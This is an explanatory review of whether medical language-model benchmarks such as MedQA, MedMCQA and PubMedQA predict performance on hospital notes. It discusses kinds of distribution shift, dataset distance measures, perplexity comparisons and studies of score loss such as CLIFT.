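# Do medical language-model benchmarks generalise to clinical notes, other languages and medical images?

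## Medical benchmarks, patient data and the kinds of shift between them

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of medical tasks with reference answers, which researchers use to score and compare computer models. Most of these models are now large language models, programs that learn to predict how a text continues from very large amounts of text, and can therefore answer questions, summarise and extract facts. The best-known medical benchmarks consist of examination questions or questions based on published papers. These benchmarks are *curated*, meaning that someone selected and corrected the text before testing models on it. Hospital text is different. An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's stored record of a patient, with notes, codes, test results and orders, and busy staff write much of its prose for colleagues who already know the case.

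The *source* is the data on which a model was scored, and the *target* is the data on which someone means to use it. *Transfer* is the extent to which a score, or a ranking of models, on the source also holds on the target. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists differences between the two, which it calls distribution shift, among the main challenges to routine clinical use. To judge whether a published score will hold at a particular hospital, one first has to know what the source and target data contain.

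### What the benchmarks contain

MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA are widely used question sets for testing medical language models. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Sayed and Schuldt (2025) found all three in the published evaluations of GPT-4, Med-PaLM 2, Claude 3 and Meditron, and in three of the four medical leaderboards (public rankings of models) they compared. The fourth, MedHELM, focuses more on clinical tasks and includes only PubMedQA of the three.

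MedQA comes from medical licensing examinations. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 English questions from real and mock versions of the US exam, and larger sets in Chinese; 1,273 of the English questions form the test set. In one question, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. The text gives his recent sexual history, his insulin pump, his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, his temperature, blood pressure and pulse, a urine test with signs of white blood cells, and a negative culture. The candidate must choose the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis* (correct), lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. The question includes all the patient information the candidate needs, along with some irrelevant details. The medical knowledge needed for the English questions is usually in textbooks. Two physicians checked 100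 of them against 18 standard textbooks and found enough evidence to answer 88.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 four-option questions for two Indian entrance examinations to postgraduate medical training, with an average length of only about 13 words. An invented question of roughly that length, which describes no patient, is "Which nerve does a fracture of the surgical neck of the humerus usually injure?", with the axillary, radial, median and ulnar nerves as options. The 21 subjects are unevenly represented. According to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), dentistry makes up 19.6% of the test set and general medicine 6.1%. Pal and colleagues cleaned the dataset by dropping questions that depended on an image or a table, running a spell checker, and putting every question, option and explanation through the proofreading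 program Grammarly.

MedMCQA scores are easy to misread because the test and development sets come from different examinations, and researchers report results on either. For example, *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used the 4,183 development questions.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests the reading of research abstracts, which report results for groups of patients rather than individuals. Each item pairs a paper's title, phrased as a question, with its abstract minus the conclusion, and the answer must be yes, no or maybe. One question is whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) afterwards. The abstract reports the arrhythmia in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others, and the answer is yes. Two annotators labelled 1,000 such items, half of which form the test set. In a sample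 of 200 items, 96.5% required reasoning about numbers.

Older benchmarks combined several datasets, and they differed in whether they included hospital text. Peng, Yan and Lu (2019), in *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, assembled BLUE from ten datasets, six from literature and similar reference text and four from clinical text. Its tasks include finding the names of diseases and drugs, linking a treatment to a problem, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BLURB, which Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in 2020, has thirteen datasets, including PubMedQA. All of them come from the biomedical literature, so a high BLURB score is not direct evidence that a model performs well on clinical notes.

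A high BLUE score is some evidence, but the average can hide differences between datasets. Peng and colleagues trained one version of BERT, a small predecessor of today's language models, on PubMed abstracts alone, and another on abstracts plus notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care patients. The overall scores were 82.2 and 82.3, but adding the notes raised the score on all four clinical datasets, by about 1.5 points on average, and lowered it on four of the six others.

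### What a hospital note contains

Here is an invented progress note, the daily entry that a hospital doctor writes about a patient:

```
1  HD3. 68M w/ HFrEF, CKD3, adm w/ SOB.
2  Feels better. Denies CP, fever.
3  [copied, HD1] On 2 L O2. Cont IV furosemide 40 BID.
4  SpO2 95% RA. Cr 1.9 (1.4).
5  CXR: no consolidation, cannot r/o early PNA.
6  ?AKI 2/2 diuresis. Hold Lasix. Cont abx per ID.
7  Dispo as d/w dtr.
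```

A colleague could easily tell from the note that a 68-year-old man with heart failure and chronic kidney disease came in short of breath and is better on his third day. He no longer needs oxygen, but his creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has risen from 1.4 to 1.9. The doctor suspects that the diuretic has injured his kidneys and stops it. Almost every line of the note presents some difficulty that the MedQA item above lacks.

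| Line | In the note | In the exam item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "HD" means hospital day. In a man with kidney disease it could as well mean haemodialysis. | Diseases and symptoms have their full names. |
| 2 | "Denies" covers the fever as well as the chest pain. | Negation is common here too, but in complete sentences. |
| 3 | The line is a paste from day 1. Neither the oxygen nor the drug order still holds. | All the statements describe one visit and agree with one another. |
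| 4 | "RA" is room air; in another note it is rheumatoid arthritis. The creatinine has no unit, and the bracket holds an older value. | Blood pressure has its unit, and the mother's rheumatoid arthritis is spelt out. |
| 5 | Pneumonia is neither present nor absent. | The findings are definite enough to leave one best option. |
| 6 | "2/2" means "secondary to". Lasix is a brand name of furosemide, so this line cancels line 3. The antibiotic has no name. | Nothing in the text reverses an earlier statement. |
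| 7 | The discharge plan is in a conversation with the daughter. | The text contains all that the answer requires. |

This man is not on furosemide, but a program that searches for the drug's name will find it in line 3 with an instruction to continue. An examiner would have deleted that line. The antibiotic is harder to identify because this note doesn't name it; the name is in the orders or in the infectious diseases team's note. The correct response to a question about the antibiotic's name is that this note doesn't contain it, but MedQA doesn't offer that option.

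An invented note cannot show how common these features are, and real notes vary. The average sentence has 10.6 words in one of BLUE's clinical datasets and 24.8 in another, which is about as long as a sentence in a PubMed abstract. Some clinical benchmark datasets also leave out much of what makes a note difficult. Two of the four in BLUE consist of pairs of single sentences, without the rest of the note, such as a paragraph pasted from two days earlier that contradicts the newer text.

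### Other text that passes for "real-world"

Researchers often call a dataset "real-world" when they mean only that it does not come from an examination. A *clinical note* is text that staff write during care, such as a progress note, a discharge summary or a radiology report. A *case report* is a published account of one patient. Its author usually knows how the case ended, chose it because it was unusual, and left out most details that proved irrelevant. An editor then revised the text. A case report is therefore medical literature, and it is much more like a MedQA vignette than a clinical note.

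In online consultations, a patient describes a complaint on a website in lay words, and a doctor replies. The patient's text may be full of misspellings and gaps, but unlike ward notes, it doesn't use clinical abbreviations such as "HFrEF" or report a doctor's examination. A model that does well on these exchanges, or on case reports, may still fail on ward notes. When a dataset is described as "real-world", it helps to check who wrote the text and whether the writer already knew the diagnosis.

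### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write *x* for an input, such as a question or a note, and *y* for the right answer to it. A dataset then has a joint distribution *p(x, y)*, which is how often each pair of input and answer occurs. There is a distribution shift when this differs between source and target. Since

*p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)*,

where *p(y|x)* is the probability of an answer given the input, the difference can enter in more than one place.

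In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while *p(y|x)* stays the same. For example, exam questions use "shortness of breath" where ward notes use "SOB". The same findings support the same diagnosis in both, but a model trained on few examples of the abbreviation may miss the diagnosis.

In a *label shift* the frequency of the answers changes, so that *p(y)* differs, while *p(x|y)*, the way each condition presents, stays the same. Imagine a model that flags pneumonia in 90% of the patients who have it and, wrongly, in 10% of those who do not. On a ward where half the patients have pneumonia, a flag is right 90% of the time. In a clinic where 5% have it, true flags make up 4.5% of all patients and false flags 9.5%, so a flag is right only 32% of the time. The model has not changed, and neither has pneumonia. PubMedQA has something close to a label shift inside it: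 55.2% of the expert-labelled answers are yes, against 92.8% in a much larger part that Jin and colleagues generated automatically from titles. A program that always answered yes would look mediocre on one and excellent on the other. (It is not a pure case, because the generated questions also differ in form.)

In a *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes, so *p(y|x)* differs. For example, the older definition of sepsis required only an infection with two general signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, while the international definition of 2016 requires organ dysfunction. The same note can therefore count as sepsis in a dataset from 2010 but not in one from 2020. Differences between countries in guidelines or drug resistance have the same effect. Pal and colleagues removed every MedMCQA question that contained the word "India", which probably removed some questions that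 would reveal such a shift because their answers depend on the country.

These categories overlap more than their names suggest. By Bayes's rule, *p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)*, so a label shift also changes *p(y|x)*. In the example above, the flagged patient in the clinic is less likely to have pneumonia than the flagged patient on the ward. The new label frequencies are enough to correct the estimate after a label shift, but not after a change of definition, because the old labels were assigned under a different definition. A move from examination text to hospital notes will usually involve some of each kind of shift.

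### Changes of task, and how to read a score

A *task change* is a difference in what the model has to do or how researchers score it, not in the data. Suppose the question about the man with painful urination no longer lists options, and the model has to name the cause in free text. The patient, the wording of his case and the right answer stay the same, but the score will probably fall because options allow elimination and guessing. Moving from a choice among five options to free extraction, such as listing every drug a text mentions, is a larger task change.

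Answer format alone can change a score. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest at random will score, on average, 60% with five options, 62.5% with four and 50% with no options. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each US question in MedQA to comply with fair-use law (though one of the two items they print still has five), so a MedQA percentage is not quite equivalent to a percentage on the examination. Comparisons between exam scores and clinical scores often set multiple choice on edited text against extraction from notes. Both the data and the task then differ, so the drop in score alone cannot show which caused it.

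The measure often changes too. *Accuracy* is the share of items that a model gets right, and it suits multiple choice. For extraction there is no fixed list of items, so researchers count the correct findings (true positives, TP), the spurious ones (false positives, FP) and the missed ones (false negatives, FN):

*precision = TP / (TP + FP)*, *recall = TP / (TP + FN)*, and *F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)*.

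If a note mentions ten drugs and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and the F1 score is 0.67. These scores depend on what counts as correct. When scoring name recognition in BLUE, Peng and colleagues required the exact stretch of text, so answering "kidney injury" instead of "acute kidney injury" counts as two errors, a spurious finding and a missed one.

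Accuracy and F1 are not interchangeable, and subtracting one from the other makes no sense. The pneumonia model above is 90% accurate both on the ward and in the clinic, but its F1 score for pneumonia is 0.90 on the ward and 0.47 in the clinic. When there are several possible answers, researchers often report *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for each answer, which gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. The program that always answers yes has an accuracy of 55.2% on the expert-labelled part of PubMedQA, but a macro-F1 of 0.24.

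Finally, scores depend on how the model was prepared for the task. *Zero-shot* prompting gives it the instructions and the item, with no worked examples; *few-shot* prompting adds a few. The first published results on these datasets came instead from small models trained on thousands of questions from the same collection. Jin and colleagues reached 36.7% on the English part of MedQA in 2020 this way, and Pal and colleagues reached 47% on MedMCQA in 2022. A zero-shot score from 2026 therefore comes from a different procedure as well as a better model.

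### Where the exam benchmarks stand in late 2026

MedQA is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to rank them. In September 2026 OpenEvidence, an American company that makes a medical search engine for clinicians, announced that its model Darwin had answered all 660 questions correctly. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. The original English test set has 1,273 questions, about twice as many, so these figures are not strictly comparable with scores on that set. An earlier perfect score that OpenEvidence announced in August 2025, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, was on the US licensing examination, not MedQA.

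Claude Fable 5 made about two mistakes, Gemini 3.7 Flash about five and GPT-5.6 Sol about six. If Darwin and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good, each question that only one of them got right would be equally likely to favour either model, and all six would favour the same model about 3% of the time. The corresponding figure is 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 50% for Claude Fable 5. So there is weak evidence that Darwin is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at this kind of question, and practically no evidence that it is better than Claude Fable 5. Half a dozen doubtful entries in the answer key would be enough to reverse the order. Memorisation is also hard to rule out, because Jin and colleagues took their questions from freely accessible websites, and a model may have seen some of them in training (*contamination*).

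The models may still differ in medical ability, but MedQA can no longer measure the differences. If every model gets full marks on a test, its scores can't be used to predict which will do well on the ward. OpenEvidence also compared the four models on three other medical benchmarks, MedXpertQA, HealthBench Professional and NOHARM, and TechTarget reports that Darwin outperformed the other three on each.

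Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the models being tested. A hospital that wants to keep its data on its own machines may run a small open model, and such models still score well below 100% on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; the largest models have far more) and found scores of 60% to 64% on MedQA, 57% to 60% on MedMCQA and 74% to 77% on PubMedQA. They conclude that these benchmarks are poor at distinguishing between models. That may be right, but the scores are too low for a ceiling at 100% to be the reason. PubMedQA has only 500 test questions, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, which is more than the whole spread among the four models. PubMedQA may also have a lower ceiling in practice, since a single human annotator, working without the paper's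 conclusion, agreed with the final labels only 78% of the time.

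## Measuring how far two medical datasets differ

A hospital usually has plenty of notes but few reference answers, because clinicians have to write the answers. Several measures of the distance between two datasets need only the texts. Because they compare only the inputs, *p(x)*, they cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as the change in the definition of sepsis. If doctors write notes the same way after such a change, these distances will stay near zero. In a covariate shift, the distances can be large even though the correct answers have not changed.

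### Word frequencies

The simplest approach is to count words. Let *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* be the share of word *i* in the two datasets, and *mᵢ* the average of the two shares. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

*JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)*, with *KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)*.

*KL* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits per word needed to encode text from *P* with a code designed for *M*. The result is 0 if all the frequencies are the same in both datasets and 1 bit if the datasets share no words.

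Suppose that "patient" and "pt" occur in a ratio of 90:10 in papers and 30:70 in notes, and ignore all other words. Their average frequencies across the two sources are 0.6 and 0.4. For the papers, 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.33 bits. For the notes, 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.4) = 0.27 bits. The divergence is the mean of these, about 0.30 bits. That is large for a difference with no medical content, since the two words mean the same thing.

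Unlike *KL*, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions, which is partly why *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024) prefers it. It also stays finite when a word is missing from one dataset. But it ignores word order, so "Pneumonia, no effusion" and "effusion, no pneumonia" have a divergence of zero. The value also depends on which words one counts. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) left out very common function words and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Standard lists of function words often include "no" and "not", which are very important in clinical notes. Counting medical concepts instead of words would merge "SOB" with "shortness of breath", but it requires a program that recognises both.

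### A classifier that separates the datasets

Another approach is to mix equal numbers of texts from the two datasets and train a classifier to identify where each text came from. If *e* is its error on texts that it did not see in training, the distance, known as the proxy A-distance, is

*d = 2(1 − 2e)*.

A classifier that can only guess has 50% error, so the distance is 0. A perfect one gives a distance of 2, and one with 5% error gives 1.8. The two datasets need to contribute equal numbers of texts, because if 90% of the texts were notes, a classifier that always answered "note" would have 10% error and give a distance of 1.6 without having learned anything.

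This measure can pick up any difference the classifier can use, including word order, but one trivial difference is enough to make the distance large. MIMIC-III has bracketed placeholders where its curators removed names and dates, and a classifier could separate it from another hospital's notes by those alone. The distance would then be close to 2 even if the notes were otherwise alike. Likewise, a classifier might separate papers from notes with 5% error mainly by detecting the abbreviation "pt". The right answers may be the same in both, and a model that knows the abbreviation may perform just as well on the notes.

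There is a theorem that connects distances of this kind to performance. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that, for a two-way classification,

*target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ*,

where *λ* is the combined error on both datasets of the single model that does best on them together. With a distance of 1.8 the middle term is 0.9, so the theorem permits almost any error on the target. It gives a ceiling, and when the distance is large the ceiling is too high to be of use. Moreover, *λ* depends on the right answers in both datasets, which is exactly what the hospital does not have.

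### Embeddings and the study of three specialties

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, in such a way that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine distance,

*1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)*,

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Here "SOB" and "shortness of breath" can come out close together, provided that the embedding model has learned the abbreviation. On the other hand, a single "no" may hardly move the embedding of a long sentence, though it reverses the answer.

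*Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (2020) tested whether such a distance correlates with performance on clinical text. Khambete, Su and colleagues took 2,955 sentences from MIMIC-III, each naming a disease from oncology, cardiology or pulmonology. The task was to classify whether the patient had the disease as yes, no or maybe. They fine-tuned SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, on seven training sets (each specialty alone, each pair, and all three) and tested each resulting model on seven test sets with the same combinations of specialties. They measured the distance between a training set and a test set as the median cosine distance over all pairs of a training sentence and a test sentence.

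Khambete and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random sentence with a certain label than to a random sentence without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on one specialty had a mean AUC of 0.92 on that specialty, 0.87 on mixtures that included it and 0.83 on sentences from other specialties. Over all 49 combinations of training set and test set, the distance between the two sets explained 35% of the variance in AUC for the label "yes", 30% for "no" and 0.3% for "maybe". For "yes", an increase of 0.01 in the distance was associated with a fall of about 0.05 in AUC. The reported p-values for "yes" and "no" are very small, but they are too small because the 49 results reuse the same seven training sets and seven test sets and so are not independent.

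A relationship that explains a third of the variance is real, but it still allows large errors in individual cases. The most instructive pairs are listed below, with the AUC for "yes".

| Trained on | Tested on | Distance | AUC | AUC of the model trained on the tested specialty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | Cardiology | 0.249 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Cardiology | Oncology | 0.253 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

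The distances are practically equal, but the oncology model did slightly better on cardiology sentences than the cardiology model did, while the cardiology model did very badly on oncology. A measure that is the same in both directions cannot capture this difference. The type of note may partly explain it. About 68% of the oncology sentences came from discharge summaries, against 3% to 4% in the other two specialties, and the oncology test set consisted entirely of discharge summaries, so moving from cardiology to oncology also changed the type of document.

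The median also has a weakness, which Khambete and colleagues illustrate with an extreme case. If 51% of the sentence pairs have a distance of 0 and 49% have a distance of 2, the median is 0 and the datasets appear identical. If the percentages are reversed, the median is 2.

### Perplexity across two hospitals

A language model gives a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, in view of the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with *N* tokens is

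*PPL = 2^H*, with *H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token | preceding tokens)*.

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so it can indicate whether a text is unfamiliar to the model a hospital intends to use. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this with OLMo, whose training text is public, and found that a statement's perplexity was closely related to how often its word sequences occurred in the training text.

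Low perplexity can also come from repetition, and notes contain a lot of copied text. In *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021), Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues measured a perplexity of 29.6 on ordinary web text for GPT-2, a small general language model from 2019. After further training on MIMIC-III notes, the model had a perplexity of 3.15 on other notes from the same dataset.

They also trained GPT-2 on the records of stroke patients at King's College Hospital in London and tested each hospital's model on the other's text. They trained a third model only on the stroke patients in MIMIC-III. The last column of this table, explained below, is calculated from their results.

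| Text | Perplexity, same hospital's model | Other hospital's model | Its perplexity | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, all conditions | 3.15 | King's | 23.98 | 2.9 |
| King's | 9.58 | MIMIC-III, all conditions | 94.19 | 3.3 |
| MIMIC-III, stroke | 5.38 | King's | 23.05 | 2.1 |
| King's | 9.58 | MIMIC-III, stroke | 119.66 | 3.6 |

The King's model, from London, had a perplexity of 23 to 24 on the American notes, but the American models had perplexities of 94 and 120 on the King's notes. Searle and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the King's records, which include outpatient notes, letters and procedure reports, whereas the American dataset, MIMIC-III, has only notes from intensive care. The King's model did about as well on all of MIMIC-III as on the notes of its stroke patients, so having the disease in common made little difference.

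The raw figures, however, exaggerate the asymmetry. Searle and colleagues give the identity

*H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)*,

where *H(P, Q)* is the average number of bits per token that text *P* costs under model *Q*. Part of this cost, *H(P)*, is the unpredictability of the text itself, and only the remainder is a penalty for using the wrong model. The King's text is harder to predict even for the King's model. One can roughly remove *H(P)* by subtracting the bits that the text costs under its own hospital's model, which gives the last column. For the model trained on all of MIMIC-III, the penalties are then 3.3 bits in one direction and 2.9 in the other, so most of the fourfold gap in perplexity came from the text and not from the transfer. With the stroke-only model a clear asymmetry remains (3.6 against 2.1), but the MIMIC-III stroke set was also much the smallest, with 8,213 documents.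 The study did not include a clinical task for these models, so it can't show whether either penalty would have cost anything in diagnosis or extraction.

### Comparing the perplexities of different models

All the models in that study use the tokenizer of GPT-2, the program that cuts text into tokens. Without a shared tokenizer the comparison would have been invalid, because perplexity is an average per token and different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Say that one model cuts a note of 1,000 characters into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, while another cuts it into 400 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. The second model looks four times better. But the first needs 200 · log₂ 16 = 800 bits for the whole note, and the second needs 400 · log₂ 4 = 800 bits as well. They predict the note equally well. Bits per character,

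*BPC = (N / C) · log₂ PPL*,

where *C* is the number of characters, comes to 0.8 for both.

This corrects only for the number of tokens. Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *CardioLM*, describe a different problem, which could make perplexity favour general models over medical ones. A general model may put nearly all its probability on the most likely word, while a specialised model spreads it over several plausible words. After "continue IV", for instance, a specialised model might divide its probability among many drugs. The general model then scores better whenever the most likely word is the correct one. Most words in a medical letter are not medical, so such cases could dominate the average.

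Danu and colleagues present this only as a possibility, but one of their comparisons fits it. On artificial Dutch cardiology documents, the general model RobBERT had a median perplexity of 12.7, while MedRoBERTa.nl, which was trained on Dutch hospital records, had 44.7. On the medical terms alone, the figures were 55.4 and 65.2, so the general model's advantage shrank from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 1.2. Differences between the two models' tokenizers could also explain these results, as could differences between the texts, since documents written for a research corpus may be tidier than the hospital records.

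These models belong to the BERT family, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. The researchers therefore used *pseudo-perplexity*, which is calculated by hiding each token in turn. If a tokenizer cuts "furosemide" into three pieces and only one is hidden, the model can easily guess it from the other two, so the score is artificially low for the very words the tokenizer handles badly. Using bits per character does not correct this, because the probabilities themselves are too high. One of the two scoring methods in *CardioLM* deals with the problem by also hiding the later pieces of the same word.

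Even a sound comparison of perplexities may be a poor guide to performance on clinical tasks. Further training on cardiology text reduced pseudo-perplexity by a factor of up to eight, yet the F1 score for finding diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs in case reports changed by at most 0.04. Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Rephrasing Electronic Health Records for Pretraining Clinical Language Models*, trained models on discharge summaries that language models had rewritten. When the rewriting models were asked to explain the medical terms, the resulting text tended to worsen perplexity on real notes but slightly improve scores on clinical tasks. This is weaker evidence, because the perplexities came from one type of model and the task scores from another.

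### Do distances predict the loss for large prompted models?

Before large language models, the distance between two datasets predicted reasonably well how much a model's performance would drop from one to the other. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared twelve distance measures over 130 pairs of source and target datasets, on part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition and sentiment analysis. The more elaborate measures predicted the drop best, but the traditional ones were still reliable.

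There is much less evidence that divergence predicts score drops for prompted models. Calderon and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the drop from the source score on seven general language tasks (1 means that the two orderings agree, 0 that they are unrelated). For small fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.53 on one task, 0.43 on another and below 0.1 on the other five. For prompted models, including GPT-4, it was between −0.04 and 0.20. One likely reason is that the prompted models were given only four worked examples from the source, so they had gained little from it that a change of target could remove. Their average drops were mostly below three points. Moving from exam questions to ward notes is a bigger change than changing the worked examples, so the correlation might be higher there.

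The drop correlated much more strongly with how much harder the target dataset was in itself, at 0.79 to 0.99 for the prompted models. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, since the drop includes the difference in difficulty. The measure is also hard to use in practice, because one cannot know how hard the target is without reference answers for it.

More recent work is mixed. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on real chatbot requests and tested them on requests from later months, other groups of users or other places. GPT-4o judged each model's responses against those of a model trained on data like the test data. They measured similarity with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that approaches 1 for identical distributions. Random samples of the same requests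 averaged 0.96.

| Change between training and test | MAUVE | Comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% |
| Other groups of users | 0.61 | 87% |
| Other places | 0.05 | 88% |

Over successive months, requests moved further from the training data and the models lost more often. This relationship did not hold across the three kinds of change. Requests from other groups of users were closer to the training data than requests from later months, yet the models lost twice as often on them. The study's design probably explains part of this, because in the comparisons over time the two competing models shared much of their training data. Perplexity barely distinguished the shifted requests from random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models' original training included so much varied text that little in the requests was improbable under the models.

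*TabMF* (2026) reports the strongest recent correlation, a rank correlation of 0.93 between an embedding distance and the published loss of accuracy, but it covers only nine tasks and uses tables rather than text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* is closer to the problem of clinical notes because it presented statements in altered forms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal signals that separate true from false statements weakened as the perplexity of the altered statements rose. The study examined internal representations on general knowledge, so it supports using perplexity as a warning sign but not to predict a clinical score.

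Some researchers look for signs of error in the model's behaviour instead of measuring distances between datasets. According to *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025), the internal representations of Llama models are more spread out on sets of questions that the models mostly answer correctly. In one comparison, the spread in the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.076 when 30% of the answers were correct to 0.089 when all were. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 0.190 to 0.194, so each model would need its own calibration.

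In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) showed language models examples of a classifier's correct and incorrect answers, had them predict its errors on new text, and ranked 15 domains by predicted accuracy. The best predictor reached an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the true order for tweets from different American cities, but only 0.39 for reviews of different product types. True accuracy varied about twice as much between cities as between product types, and a ranking is easier to recover when the differences are larger. A hospital might rank its departments this way if accuracy differs a lot between them, but it would still need reference answers for the source data, and the ranking would not show whether even the best department's score is good enough.

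## Measuring a loss of performance and finding its causes

Once a hospital has reference answers for a sample of its notes, it can score a model directly on that sample. Suppose a model scores 90% on a published benchmark and 72% on the notes. The notes may well be harder for the model, but an inflated benchmark score, a change in the questions or the scoring, or an unlucky sample could also explain part of the 18-point drop.

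### The three gaps

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split such a loss into three parts. Let *S* be the published test set and *D* the distribution it came from, meaning all the items that the same procedure could have produced. *S′* and *D′* are the equivalents for the target. If *F* is the score, then

*F(S) − F(S′) = [F(S) − F(D)] + [F(D) − F(D′)] + [F(D′) − F(S′)]*.

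The *adaptivity gap*, *F(S) − F(D)*, is the amount by which the published test set overstates the model's performance. It arises because developers try many versions of a model and keep the ones that score well on that set. The *distribution gap*, *F(D) − F(D′)*, is the true difference in performance between source and target. The *generalisation gap*, *F(D′) − F(S′)*, is the sampling error in the target score.

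Suppose the model above would score 87% on an unlimited supply of new benchmark questions and 70% on all the hospital's notes. The 18-point drop is then 90 − 72 = (90 − 87) + (87 − 70) + (70 − 72) = 3 + 17 − 2. The hospital knows only the 90 and the 72, but it could estimate the 87 by writing new questions using the benchmark's own procedure. The likely size of the generalisation gap depends on the number of items. At an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about six points either way for 200 questions and about two for 1,500.

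An item consists of a text, a question and a reference answer, so new question wording or a new labelling policy contributes to the distribution gap, as does a change in the text.

Miller and colleagues kept those other things constant. They used SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of the passage. Its F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference. They first built a second Wikipedia test set with the original instructions and software, and more than 100 models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on it. The researchers answered about 1,000 of the questions themselves and lost 2.7 points, so the new set was probably a little harder, and there is no sign that years of competition had inflated the models' scores. They then built test sets from newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews in the same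 way. The models lost on average 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on the Reddit posts and 17.4 on the Amazon reviews, while the humans lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Since people could still find the answers, the change of text must account for most of the models' loss.

It was much harder to identify which features of the text caused the loss. Miller and colleagues sorted the questions by answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required, and reweighted the SQuAD results to match the mix in each new test set. None of this explained more than a small part of the loss.

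### CLIFT: twelve models on notes from MIMIC-III

*CLIFT* (Pal, 2023) applies the same method to hospital notes. It tests twelve models, all small relatives of BERT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Pal fine-tuned the models on emrQA, a collection of more than a million questions about clinical notes. Experts wrote question templates for it, such as "How was the diagnosis of … made?", and a program filled in the blanks from existing annotations. Each answer is again a span of text from the note. Pal then built five test sets from MIMIC-III notes, with 7,500 questions in all.

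The models scored between 85.7 and 91.7 on emrQA's own test questions. The last column below, calculated from Pal's scores, is the rank correlation between the models' results on emrQA and on the new set.

| New test set | Questions | F1 | Loss in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 2,000 | 32.6–45.3 | 43.8–55.0 | 0.66 |
| Cancer | 1,500 | 25.5–37.3 | 50.1–64.9 | −0.11 |
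| Heart disease | 1,500 | 21.4–29.9 | 58.6–70.4 | −0.26 |
| Medication | 1,500 | 17.3–25.0 | 64.9–71.0 | 0.52 |
| Obesity | 1,000 | 12.6–19.9 | 70.0–77.1 | 0.54 |

Pal reports losses "ranging from 43.82% to 73.07%", but these figures are F1 points, not percentages of the original scores. The model with the smallest loss fell from 89.16 to 45.34, which is 43.82 points, or 49% of its original score. The reported range also leaves out a larger loss of 77.08 points, by PubMedBERT on the obesity questions. As proportions of the original scores, the losses range from 49% to 85%.

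### How much of the CLIFT loss is due to the notes?

It is unclear how much of these large losses the notes caused, because Pal also added new question templates, removed punctuation, spelt out some abbreviations and cut the notes into pieces about a quarter as long as emrQA's texts. Of 25,000 generated questions, 15,000 were of too poor quality to keep, and further checks reduced the rest to 7,500. Some of these changes should have made the task easier. The study had no human baseline and no fresh set of emrQA questions, so it can't separate the three gaps in its formula.

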